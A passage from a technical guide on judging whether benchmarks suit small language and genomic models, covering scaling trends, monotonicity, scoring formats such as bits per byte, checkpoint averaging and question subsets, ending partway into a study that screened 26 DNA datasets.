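where C is compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A and α differ between benchmarks. If α were 0.15 and a model had a Q of 0.50, ten times the compute would raise it to 0.61 and a hundred times to 0.71. The fitted curves predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of 2 points. The fit left out models less than 5 points above chance, so it describes how scores rise once a model can do some of the task.

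To separate the effects of data and size, a developer can train a grid of models that varies both. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, did this with models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens. For each of nine benchmarks, they fitted the loss on the correct answer:

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, both in billions. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the data exponent β is 0.96 and the size exponent α is 0.23. Ten times the data would therefore shrink the data term by a factor of 9, while ten times the parameters would shrink the size term by a factor of only 1.7. The factors for data and size are 3.0 and 2.5 on HellaSwag, and 1.2 and 1.4 on CommonsenseQA.

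These exponents need careful reading because they describe how fast each term shrinks but not how large it was to begin with. For StrategyQA, α is exactly 2.0000, which suggests that the fitting program hit a preset limit. All the models also had the same peak learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

### Monotonicity

*Monotonicity* is how consistently a score moves in one direction. *FineWeb2* and Qian and colleagues compute Spearman's ρ between training progress and score for each model, then average over the set of models F:

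monotonicity = (1/|F|) Σ ρ(tokens seen, scores)

Madaan and colleagues use Kendall's τ instead, so anyone reporting a result should name the statistic. For their ten 7-billion-parameter runs, τ was 0.99 on HellaSwag and TriviaQA, 0.88 on ARC Challenge, 0.56 on COPA and 0.09 on MMLU in its standard format.

The low values have different explanations. On COPA, a τ of 0.56 means that 78% of checkpoint pairs were in the right order. The models had learned the task, but scores on such a short test are noisy. On MMLU, the models were still scoring at chance, so there was almost no improvement to detect.

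High monotonicity can also mislead. If chance is 25, a score that rises steadily from 25.0 to 25.9 has a perfect rank correlation, so the evaluator should also check that the final score is well above chance. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so random drift within one run can look like a trend. Averaging over several runs helps because scores will drift up in some and down in others.

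Requiring exact order is a stricter test than either correlation. If scores were unrelated to scale, five models would come out in perfect order only once in 120 times, so a pass is strong evidence. A failure is weaker evidence, because single runs will put at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order about 30% of the time even if each model is truly better than the last by twice the seed variation.

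### The Mosaic calibration

In 2024, the Mosaic Research team at Databricks screened the 39 public benchmarks in its Evaluation Gauntlet, which covered language understanding, reading comprehension, symbolic problem solving, world knowledge, common sense and programming. The team trained five models of 3 billion parameters each on 60 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens (20 to 500 per parameter). It then checked on which benchmarks the models' scores rose in exact order of training data.

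Databricks describes this as a test of scale in general, but only the amount of training data changed. (The compute it reports, 2.1 × 10²² to 5.4 × 10²³ operations, is about 20 times what the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives. The order of the models is the same either way.)

| Result | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Scores rose in order however many solved examples the prompt contained | Kept the benchmark |
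| Scores rose in order only with certain numbers of examples | Kept it, with a default number of examples that worked |
| Scores did not rise steadily, and in some cases fell | Removed it |
| Scores were no better than random guessing | Kept it, with a warning |

StrategyQA was in the second group. Its scores rose with training when the prompt had no solved examples and tended to fall when it had one. A team that tried only the one-example prompt would have rejected a benchmark that worked without examples.

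The team suspected that, in the benchmarks it removed, one answer was much more common than the others, the same question recurred with small variations, or experts disagreed about the right answers. It recommended inspecting such benchmarks by hand but did not report which fault affected which benchmark. Since there was only one model for each amount of data, the team may have removed some benchmarks because of chance variation in their scores.

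The team deliberately made an exception for the benchmarks at chance level, which included MMLU and maths tests. It kept them because they are useful for stronger models and measure abilities the team wanted to improve, and it accepted that they would add noise to the overall score. This was sensible, because models often rise above chance on MMLU only late in training, but the team could have kept the noise out of the average by reporting these benchmarks separately.

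Databricks acknowledged that its method assumes scaling laws are "a stronger ground truth" than any individual benchmark. The team wrote that its decision about a benchmark would be misguided if the benchmark measures an ability that doesn't always improve with scale. It also warned that other model families might give different results.

### When training time and model size disagree

*Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for language models that process very long texts. Before interpreting the model's results, the paper checks how steadily scores on 15 benchmarks rose during pretraining, using 24 runs that covered three architectures at eight sizes from 257 million to 8 billion parameters. A run counted as monotonic only if its score improved from each evaluation to the next.

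The table sets six of the benchmarks beside the final scores of the new architecture at two sizes.

| Benchmark | Evaluations that improved | Monotonic runs | Score at 1.4 billion | Score at 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 100% | 24 of 24 | 62.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA | 86% | 14 of 24 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| MMLU | 60% | 5 of 24 | 27.2 | 57.8 |
| GSM8K | 56% | 3 of 24 | 2.7 | 28.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 49% | 0 of 24 | 20.7 | 70.6 |
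| BoolQ | 40% | 0 of 24 | 62.8 | 67.1 |

Scores that varied at random would improve about half the time, so CommonsenseQA looks like pure noise by this test. Yet it has the strongest trend by model size in the table, rising by 50 points. Its questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did no better. Seven of the eight model sizes were that large or smaller, so most of the runs had little improvement to detect. CommonsenseQA is useless for following small models through training, but it clearly separates an 8-billion-parameter model from a much smaller one.

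About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", and all the models with 1.4 billion parameters scored between 62% and 63%, about what a model would get by always answering "yes". A small model that starts to use the content of the questions may at first score no higher than that.

The runs probably had only a handful of evaluations each. On PIQA, the ten runs that were not monotonic must have failed to improve at about a third of their evaluations (one of three, say, or two of six) to bring the average down to 86%. Hardly any benchmark would meet such a strict criterion if evaluations were frequent, so counts of monotonic runs are comparable only between benchmarks with the same evaluation schedule.

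At 8 billion parameters, the new architecture scored 7.9 points below its closest rival design on BoolQ. Cabannes and colleagues rightly treat that gap with caution because BoolQ is so unstable. However, CommonsenseQA scores did not rise monotonically in any run either, and the researchers give no similar warning about the new architecture's 3.8-point lead on that benchmark. Deciding which benchmarks to trust before looking at the results would avoid this inconsistency.

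### Forty genomic models of different sizes

Few groups can afford to train a series of models, so evaluators often compare the sizes and scores of models that others have released. *GENEB* does this for 40 genomic models on 100 tasks in 13 categories. It trains a logistic regression on each frozen model's outputs and scores the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect.

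Spearman's ρ between size and average score was 0.573. Leaving out one model, Evo-1, which was pretrained only on bacteria and similar organisms, raised it to 0.694. Larger models do better on average, but there are many exceptions. Among the 36 models whose pretraining suited the tasks, *GENEB* found 25 cases in which a model beat another at least five times its size. MutBERT, with 86 million parameters, beat the 537-million-parameter eccDNAMamba by 0.110. The number of such cases is hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on how many of the 630 pairs differ at least fivefold in size. (The conference slides for *GENEB* give slightly different figures, a correlation of 0.565 and 31 cases.)

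The correlation between model size and score was positive in every category, ranging from 0.587 for histone marks to 0.240 for chromatin accessibility (how open a stretch of DNA is to the cell's machinery). With 40 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.24 runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so it is unclear whether size matters for chromatin accessibility.

Rejecting the chromatin datasets for this reason would be a mistake. The models differ in architecture, tokeniser and pretraining data as well as size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. On average over all categories, eccDNAMamba scored 0.131 below GenomeOcean-500M, a transformer of similar size, but on chromatin accessibility it scored 0.124 higher. The datasets clearly detect differences between models, and some of those differences may come from architecture. To find out whether they also detect the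 effect of size, an evaluator would need to test several sizes of the same model.

### Why a trend may be missing

| Cause | What the scores look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard for these models | At chance, with no direction | Test larger models, or give partial help with each question |
| Saturated | Close to the highest possible score | Test smaller models or earlier checkpoints |
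| Models too similar | Above chance, but with differences smaller than the noise | Widen the range of data or size |
| Wrong labels | Flat, or levelling off early | Have people answer a sample of the questions |
| One answer too common | Close to the share of the most common answer, sometimes with sudden swings | Count how often the model gives each answer |
| Unrelated pretraining data | Flat for one kind of pretraining but not another | Test a model pretrained on relevant data |
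| An ability that gets worse | A steady fall, often to below chance | Check the labels, then test several families and a wider range of sizes |

A benchmark that is too hard can look like a broken one. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to distinguish the two without training a larger model. They tested language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Scores stayed at the noise floor until training compute reached about 10²² operations. The team then added to each prompt a worked solution with half its words hidden, reworded so that it didn't give away the final answer. With these hints, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with compute.

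The team also used hints to forecast scores on the original problems, which helps check whether scores with hints rise only because larger models use hints better. For these forecasts, a stronger model helped choose each word of the answer. A curve fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations predicted the unaided score of a model trained with 10²³ (25.9%) to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. For GSM8K at least, small models' scores with hints were a better guide than their unaided scores to how larger models would do without help.

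The range of models can also be too narrow to show a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared ten tasks that appear in two earlier collections of models. BoolQ showed no trend in the *DataDecide* models, whose pretraining losses were close together, but it did in the other collection, which covered a wider range.

Scattered labelling errors are an unlikely cause of a completely flat trend. Suppose a share e of the labels on a yes/no test is wrong at random. A model with a true accuracy of a will score

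a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the trend keeps 80% of its slope. The trend would disappear only if half the labels were wrong or the errors were concentrated in the questions that models are still learning to answer. With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect model would score only 90%, so scores that level off there may have reached the maximum.

*GENEB* makes two comparisons of pretraining data between models with the same architecture and type of tokeniser. Models pretrained on many kinds of organisms beat one pretrained mainly on microbes by 0.084 on average, and by 0.222 at finding splice sites. Bacterial genes rarely contain splice sites, so adding more bacterial DNA would probably do little for that task, however good the dataset was.

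### Scores that fall as models grow

On some valid tests, larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. They checked the entries on both public and private models so that entrants couldn't exploit the quirks of one model family.

"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" proposes four reasons why scores on some tasks fall as models get larger. A model may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in its prompt. For example, when one task asks for an unusual ending to a famous quotation, larger models are more likely to give the familiar ending. A model may also imitate bad reasoning in its training text, do an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow solved examples that are correct but misleading.

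Swapping "true" and "false" in an easy quiz would produce the same downward trend, so the organisers had people answer at least 50 questions from each task. Their answers matched the labels 98% to 100% of the time. Full agreement on 50 questions still allows a label error rate of up to about 6%, but by the formula above, that is far too low to turn a rising trend into a falling one.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) retested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores still fell steadily on only four tasks, while they fell and then recovered on six and rose on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt changed the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat trends.

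Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. They also had only four sizes of PaLM, so a recovery could depend on a single model, and on many of the U-shaped tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. An evaluator screening a benchmark may see scores rise or fall with size depending on which model sizes are available. Scores can also rise with size and then fall, as they did on one contest task that tested whether models would obey instructions planted in their input.

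Those tasks were designed to trip models up, but declines also occur within ordinary benchmarks. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 vision-language models from four families on eight benchmarks. Overall scores mostly rose with size. The team then compared every pair of models from the same family on each type of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one.

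Many of these cases may be luck. Only 133 had a p-value below 0.05, and with so many comparisons, some will reach that level by chance. Luck is a less likely explanation for the strongest cases. On a set of 150 jigsaw questions, Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model got 44 right that its 32-billion-parameter model got wrong, while the larger model got 11 right that the smaller one got wrong. If the two were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the smaller model would happen about four times in a million. That probability is still below 0.05 after multiplying by the number of comparisons. The cause might not be size itself, since models in a family can also differ in training data and image processing.

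*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text. On 115 of 1,485 problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, 66.1% to 41.5%. That difference is probably inflated, because the problems were selected for showing a gap. Limiting the length of answers reversed the order, which suggests that some of the large models' failures came from how they answered rather than what they knew.

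### Is scaling a firmer truth than a benchmark?

The Mosaic team's assumption is well supported for pretraining loss, which falls predictably with compute over many orders of magnitude. The evidence for downstream scores is more mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed a smooth, predictable trend as pretraining loss fell. Scores on the other 28 were noisy, stayed flat, fell, changed direction or jumped suddenly.

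Some of that 61% of tasks could still pass a scaling check, because the study tested whether a simple curve could forecast scores. If models jump suddenly from chance to 80% on a task, such a curve can't forecast their scores, but the task still puts weak and strong models in the right order. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, also conclude that no simple formula fits every task. They trained a neural network on the score histories of public models, and it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

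The trend also depends on the set-up, which is a more serious problem for screening. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one of the collections that Lourie, Hu and Cho compared but rose steadily in the other, possibly because the first gave models fewer answer options. Even comparisons based on pretraining loss depend on the text used to measure it. When the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset reached good scores on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed.

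The smooth curves that Krajewski and colleagues report are compatible with Lourie, Hu and Cho's finding that downstream scaling is unreliable, although Krajewski's team presents them as a challenge to such claims. Krajewski's team fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters, left out scores near chance, and used 12 popular benchmarks. Lourie, Hu and Cho used a wider range of tasks without these controls. Many well-known benchmarks seem to scale predictably under controlled conditions, but an evaluator can't assume this for a new benchmark or a loosely matched set of models.

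Selecting benchmarks by their scaling trend also makes some later conclusions circular. If a team keeps only the benchmarks on which more training helps, its average score will rise with training even if the models don't improve at everything that matters. Bigger models will look like a safe choice, and the average will leave out any ability that has declined.

Developers can also check whether a benchmark's results agree with performance after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 language models, describes using Kendall's rank correlation to measure this agreement and keeping only benchmarks that showed it and were also stable during pretraining. This check is closer to the model's eventual use, but it requires post-training several models first.

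Scaling is most reliable as a standard when the models share a recipe, are equally well tuned and differ greatly in compute. If a benchmark can't distinguish a model from one with 25 times less training, there is good reason to inspect it. The decision to remove it should depend on what the inspection finds. Noise, bad labels and a dominant answer are faults in the benchmark. If the labels are right and several families of models still get worse as they grow, the fault is probably in the models, and a developer would want to know about it.

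## Changing how a benchmark is scored before discarding it

Changing how a benchmark is scored takes much less work than building a new one, so it is worth trying before discarding a benchmark that seems unsuitable for small models. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that scored at about chance on MMLU, with a monotonicity of 0.09. When the team scored the same models on the same questions in a different way, monotonicity rose to 0.95, so the problem was the scoring rather than the questions.

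### Answer letters and answer text

In MMLU's standard format, the prompt lists four options labelled A to D, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. In the *cloze* format, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four answer texts as continuations.

| MMLU, ten 7-billion-parameter models | Answer letter | Answer text |
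|---|---|---|
| Average score | 25.86 | 37.47 |
| Seed variation (points) | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Monotonicity (Kendall's τ) | 0.09 | 0.95 |

To answer by letter, a model has to work out which option is right and then connect that option to its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats these as two stages of computation. A model that hasn't learned the second stage will score at chance however many facts it knows. To answer by text, a model only has to predict the next words, which pretraining teaches it to do.

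Letter scores overtake text scores with more training. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its letter score jumped above its text score at around 800 billion tokens and stayed there. The finished 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scores 78.7% by letter and 60.6% by text. This is probably because a model that can use the letters also benefits from seeing the options side by side. Some questions hardly make sense without the options, such as those that begin "Which of the following" or offer "None of the above". Text scoring also depends on wording, so a right answer in unusual words can score lower than a wrong one in common words.

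Which format works better also depends on the task. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models in both formats, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Answer letter | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |

HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, so scoring the text of each answer matches the task. These models appear barely able to do the benchmark when scored on answer letters instead. Including up to ten solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gaps between the two scoring methods but often didn't close them.

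Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick the better format for each question, and accuracy rose. However, the classifier sees which option is correct, so part of the gain may come from learning to pick whichever format makes models more likely to get that question right. Choosing one format for the whole benchmark is safer for ranking models.

Madaan and colleagues recommend the answer-text format for comparing small pretraining runs. They note that scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92 across 70 models. This correlation is weaker support than it sounds, because the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters, and almost any two sensible tests would give similar results across so wide a range. By contrast, the six Norwegian models whose ranking nearly reversed under a new set-up were all the same size.

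The letter format is most misleading when one model has learned to use the letters and the other hasn't, because two models with the same factual knowledge can then have very different scores. The OLMES suite tests each model in both the letter and text formats and keeps the better score. This avoids most chance-level scores, but it can compare one model's letter score with another's text score.

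### Bits per byte

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question rises only when the right answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. Accuracy is even less sensitive in maths and programming, where the whole answer has to be right, so a model can get much better at predicting each token while its score hardly moves. Suppose a correct solution has 20 tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 50% will write the whole solution about once in a million tries. At 80% per token, it will succeed about 1% of the time.

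*Bits per byte* (BPB) uses the probability of the correct answer directly:

BPB = −log₂ p(correct answer) / number of bytes in the answer

A lower BPB (bits per byte) is better. Each character in plain English text is one byte, so if a model gives the five-letter answer "Solar" a probability of 1/32, which is 5 bits, its BPB is 5/5 = 1. If the probability rises to 1/8, which is 3 bits, BPB falls to 3/5 = 0.6, even if the model still ranks the wrong answer "Coal" higher.

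Heineman and colleagues compared BPB with each benchmark's usual score. Each table cell gives the result with the usual score, then with BPB. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap-based version. Scaling error is the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score, and decision accuracy is the accuracy of using 150-million-parameter models to predict how 1-billion-parameter models rank.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Scaling error | Decision accuracy |
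|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 11.9% → 1.9% | 51.0% → 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 23.6% → 1.0% | 68.3% → 95.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 38.6% → 5.9% | 46.0% → 76.7% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 1.4% → 1.0% | 74.3% → 95.3% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 → 48.0 | 0.4% → 1.9% | 55.0% → 80.0% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 → 64.8 | 5.1% → 6.6% | 47.7% → 62.3% |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 7.6% → 27.8% | 59.7% → 61.7% |
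| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 0.5% → 1.3% | 73.3% → 72.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 3.6% → 5.9% | 68.7% → 65.7% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks tested, and scaling error fell on 73%. Some of the largest gains came in maths and programming, where small models get almost nothing right.

The bottom rows show that the signal-to-noise ratio alone can be misleading. It rose nearly eightfold on CommonsenseQA while decision accuracy fell by 3 points. On PIQA it doubled, but decision accuracy hardly changed. SQuAD's scaling error became much worse, though this may be partly due to dividing by a small number. In a related fit, the curve missed the large model's BPB by only 0.05, but the true value was only about 0.15.

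A continuous score can't fix every problem. When Madaan and colleagues used probability-based scores on their ten models, monotonicity rose from 0.56 to 0.90 on COPA, but only from 0.09 to 0.15 on MMLU with answer letters, because the models still couldn't use the letters. On GSM8K it fell from 0.74 to 0.30.

### Does BPB still measure the task?

The decision accuracies above use the same score for the small and the large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore means that BPB at 150 million parameters predicts the order by BPB at 1 billion. But people use the benchmark to find out which training text will produce a model that solves more problems. The 1-billion-parameter models' results couldn't show this, because those models solve only about 1% or 2% of the problems.

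BPB and accuracy might disagree for two reasons. First, BPB ignores the wrong answers, so a model that doubles the probability of both "Solar" and "Coal" lowers its BPB by 0.2 without changing its choice. It may have learned only that questions about energy have answers about energy. Second, BPB in maths depends on how well the model predicts one particular written solution. Training on text in the same style could lower BPB without making the model better at maths.

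*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a smooth score and task results diverge. The method prepends each document's web address to its text for the first 90% of pretraining. The paper measures *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

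| 1.6-billion-parameter model | Perplexity | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 160 billion tokens | 13.2 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary training, 240 billion tokens | 12.9 | 56.7 |
| With web addresses, 160 billion tokens | 13.3 | 56.7 |

The model trained with web addresses has the worst perplexity of the three but ties for the best task average. The evidence is modest because each row is a single run and, with 1,000 questions per task, each average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Perplexity on general text is also less closely related to the task than the BPB of correct answers. Still, the models here differed in how they were trained, which is when a smooth score is most likely to favour the wrong model.

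*Olmo 3* limits this risk by using BPB only in Base Easy, its suite for small models. It made this choice after plotting scores for 25 of its own small models and 70 released models to find the scale at which each measure becomes informative. A simpler check is whether BPB ranks models in the same order as accuracy does, using models strong enough for accuracy to separate them.

### Averaging over checkpoints and tasks

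If the score itself is sound but jumps around late in training, an evaluator can average it over the last few checkpoints. This needs no new training, only more testing. It does have a limit, because all the checkpoints of a run share the same seed. If seed variation is σ_s, independent noise between checkpoints is σ_c, and the evaluator averages k checkpoints, the standard deviation is

√( σ_s² + σ_c² / k )

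If both sources of noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the score of a single checkpoint has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, and the average of five checkpoints has one of 0.55. Averaging more checkpoints can't bring it below 0.5, because averaging reduces only one of the two sources.

Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of both the 60-million-parameter models and the 1-billion-parameter models they were predicting. Decision accuracy on individual benchmarks changed by less than 3 points in either direction, whether they used bits per byte or the usual scores. Averaging helped more with scaling predictions, reducing the error on 20 of 30 tasks. The error fell from 7.5 points to 3.9 on GSM8K but rose from 7.7 to 8.9 on HumanEval.

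Developers also compare models partway through training to stop bad runs early. For this, the team used a moving average that gives recent checkpoints more weight. At almost any point in training, this average predicted the models' final ranking better than a single checkpoint did. A moving average lags behind a rising score, but this does little harm if every model has the same training schedule.

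Averaging over tasks is riskier. In the 60-million-parameter comparison, averaging checkpoints raised the decision accuracy of the 30-task average from 62% to 77% with the usual scores, but lowered it from 62% to 50% for an average of tasks with written answers. These swings suggest that a few unstable tasks dominate the averages.

At 32 billion parameters, the average of the knowledge tasks had relative noise of 0.056, although none of the 18 knowledge tasks listed individually had more than 0.021. An average can't have higher relative noise than its noisiest member, so the cause must be a task outside that list or a faulty result at one checkpoint. At all four model sizes, HellaSwag alone had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than a nine-task average that included it.

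*Olmo 3* averages scores only within groups of similar benchmarks. Its developers collected 23,000 scores from 70 released models and grouped the benchmarks that ranked those models similarly. They then moved a few benchmarks between groups by hand so that each group had a single format. This produced six groups, including maths, code and multiple-choice science questions. A developer who changes the code in the training text can look at the code average, without noise from thirty unrelated tasks.

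### Keeping only some of the subtasks

MMLU covers 57 subjects, and some rank models better than others. Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio for each subject, then built a subset by adding subjects from the highest ratio down. With only 16 subjects, the subset had a higher ratio than the full benchmark, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher. For AutoBencher, the large set of questions written by a language model, a subset of six subtasks gave a gain of 5 points.

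A gain of 2.6 points amounts to about eight of the 300 pairs of recipes. It is also probably an overestimate, because the same models were used to choose the subjects and to test the choice. An evaluator should choose subtasks with one set of models and confirm the gain with another.

Wrong labels are one possible reason why some subjects have low signal-to-noise ratios. MMLU-Redux, an earlier project, checked MMLU's labels by hand. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Heineman and colleagues take this as evidence that a low ratio may indicate poor quality. But if errors and ratios were unrelated, about seven subjects would still be on both lists on average, and an overlap of ten or more would occur about 8% of the time. A low ratio is a good reason to check a subject's labels, but it can't replace checking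 them.

### Cutting a benchmark to 100 questions

Other methods select individual questions, usually to save money. Many of them use *item response theory*, which comes from human testing. It gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates weak from strong test takers. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

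The tinyBenchmarks method uses this to pick 100 questions that represent a whole benchmark. Madaan and colleagues applied it to their ten models. The last column of the table gives the seed variation we would expect if only the number of questions changed and a new seed affected each answer independently. It is the original figure multiplied by √(N/100).

| Benchmark | Questions (N) | Seed variation, all questions | Seed variation, 100 questions | Expected from size alone |
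|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 2.73 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 |

On HellaSwag, the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order when their true scores differ by one point rises from under 0.1% to 37%. A second version of the method, which uses the fitted curves to correct the score, has an even higher seed variation of 2.42.

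This doesn't contradict the MMLU result, because the two subsets differed in size and purpose. Sixteen MMLU subjects of average size contain about 3,900 questions. When Heineman and colleagues drew random samples from six benchmarks, all six improved as the samples grew to about 1,000 questions, and some gained little after that. The MMLU subset was large enough that dropping the worst subjects added little noise, but 100 questions is far too few to keep noise low. Heineman and colleagues also chose subjects that separate models well, while tinyBenchmarks is designed to reproduce each model's score on the full benchmark.

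Choosing different questions for each model can make small sets steadier. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, start with one question and use the answer to update their estimate of the model's ability. They then ask whichever remaining question has the highest value of

a² p(1 − p)

The adaptive method favours questions with high discrimination that the model has about an even chance of getting right. Jumpiness is the sum of all the rises and falls in the score during training, divided by the net change, so a steady climb has a jumpiness of about 1. With 100 questions, jumpiness was 19.8 for random samples, 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.1 for the adaptive method. The adaptive method also selected a mislabelled MMLU question about once per 100 tests, while most random samples included one.

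The method needs up-to-date curves. Hofmann and colleagues fitted theirs to 102 existing models. If none of those models could answer a group of questions, those questions all get the same difficulty, and the curves can't separate new models that can answer some of them. Madaan and colleagues had a similar problem when they measured discrimination with weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. On GSM8K, the discrimination values from the weaker and stronger models had a correlation of −0.30.

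For fixed subsets, random sampling is hard to beat once there are enough questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked how far apart two models must be for a subset to order them as the full benchmark does at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method met this standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, more than half of the comparisons between 8-billion-parameter models were unreliable. Comparing fairly similar models often took 250 questions, and at that size random samples did about as well as the methods designed to select questions.

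In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 70 benchmarks, measuring how far a subset's scores were from the full scores. On text benchmarks, scores from a random tenth of the questions were off by 3.2 points on average. Most samples came close to the full scores, but a few were much further off because they happened to contain unusually easy or hard questions, which moved every model's score in the same direction.

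That shared error cancels in a ranking if every model gets the same questions. Under the simplifying assumptions that Ling and colleagues make, the error in the gap between two models has a standard deviation of

cσ√( 2(1 − ρ) )

where cσ is the standard error of one model's score and ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across questions. Take 100 questions from a benchmark of 1,000 on which both models score 50%. Each score has a standard error of 4.7 points. If ρ is 0.8, the error in the gap is only 3.0 points, but if ρ is zero, it is 6.7.

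To avoid the worst samples, Ling and colleagues test five models on a pool of questions four times as large as the subset they want. They draw 128 random subsets from the pool and keep the one on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. This reduced the average error on text benchmarks from 3.2 points to 2.7 when they kept a tenth of the questions. They also built subsets using older models and tested those subsets on newer models. Random samples were off by 2.0 points, their method by 1.7 and tinyBenchmarks by 2.3. Every method that learned from past models' answers did worse than random sampling. An evaluator who has to shorten a benchmark for future models should therefore start with a random sample of at least several hundred questions and give every model the same ones.

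## A full screening of DNA datasets and the bias it can introduce

If a dataset still looks unsuitable after an evaluator has tried other ways of scoring it, the remaining option is to drop it. In their April 2026 paper, Tang, Qi and colleagues checked 26 DNA datasets for seed variation, pretraining benefit and scaling trend, kept seven, and ranked three pretrained models on those seven. But they chose the datasets using the results of one of the three models, which then ranked first.

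### From 26 datasets to seven

The datasets come from three public collections.

| Collection | What the datasets cover | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| BEND | Chromatin accessibility, histone marks, CpG methylation (a chemical tag on the DNA itself) | 3 of 3 |
| Genomic Benchmarks | Four on elements that control genes, one on chromatin accessibility | 1 of 5 |
| Nucleotide Transformer benchmark | Ten on histone marks, five on promoters and enhancers (stretches that switch genes on or boost them), three on splice sites | 3 of 18 |

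Tang and colleagues screened the datasets with DNABERT, a predecessor of DNABERT-2 that reads DNA in overlapping six-letter pieces. They pretrained a small, eight-layer version on the human genome, froze it, and trained a small convolutional network on its outputs, with three random seeds per dataset.

For stability, they took the logarithm of DNABERT's standard deviation across seeds on each dataset. They rejected any dataset whose logarithm was more than one standard deviation above the average of the 26, which corresponds to a standard deviation across seeds of more than 1.41 percentage points.

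To check for pretraining benefit, they trained three networks from scratch: a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain network with no built-in handling of sequence order), a convolutional network and a U-Net. Their written criterion requires only that the pretrained model beat a linear classifier, but in practice they also removed datasets on which one of the from-scratch networks did best. They name six such datasets: all three splice-site datasets, two promoter datasets and one histone dataset.

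To check the scaling trend, they pretrained models on increasing amounts of data and fitted a straight line to the scores. A dataset passed if the slope was positive and R² was above 0.4.

Next they compared DNABERT with DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA on the seven datasets that remained after screening. The team used small versions of all three models that it had pretrained on the human genome, so the results don't rank the versions that the models' developers released.

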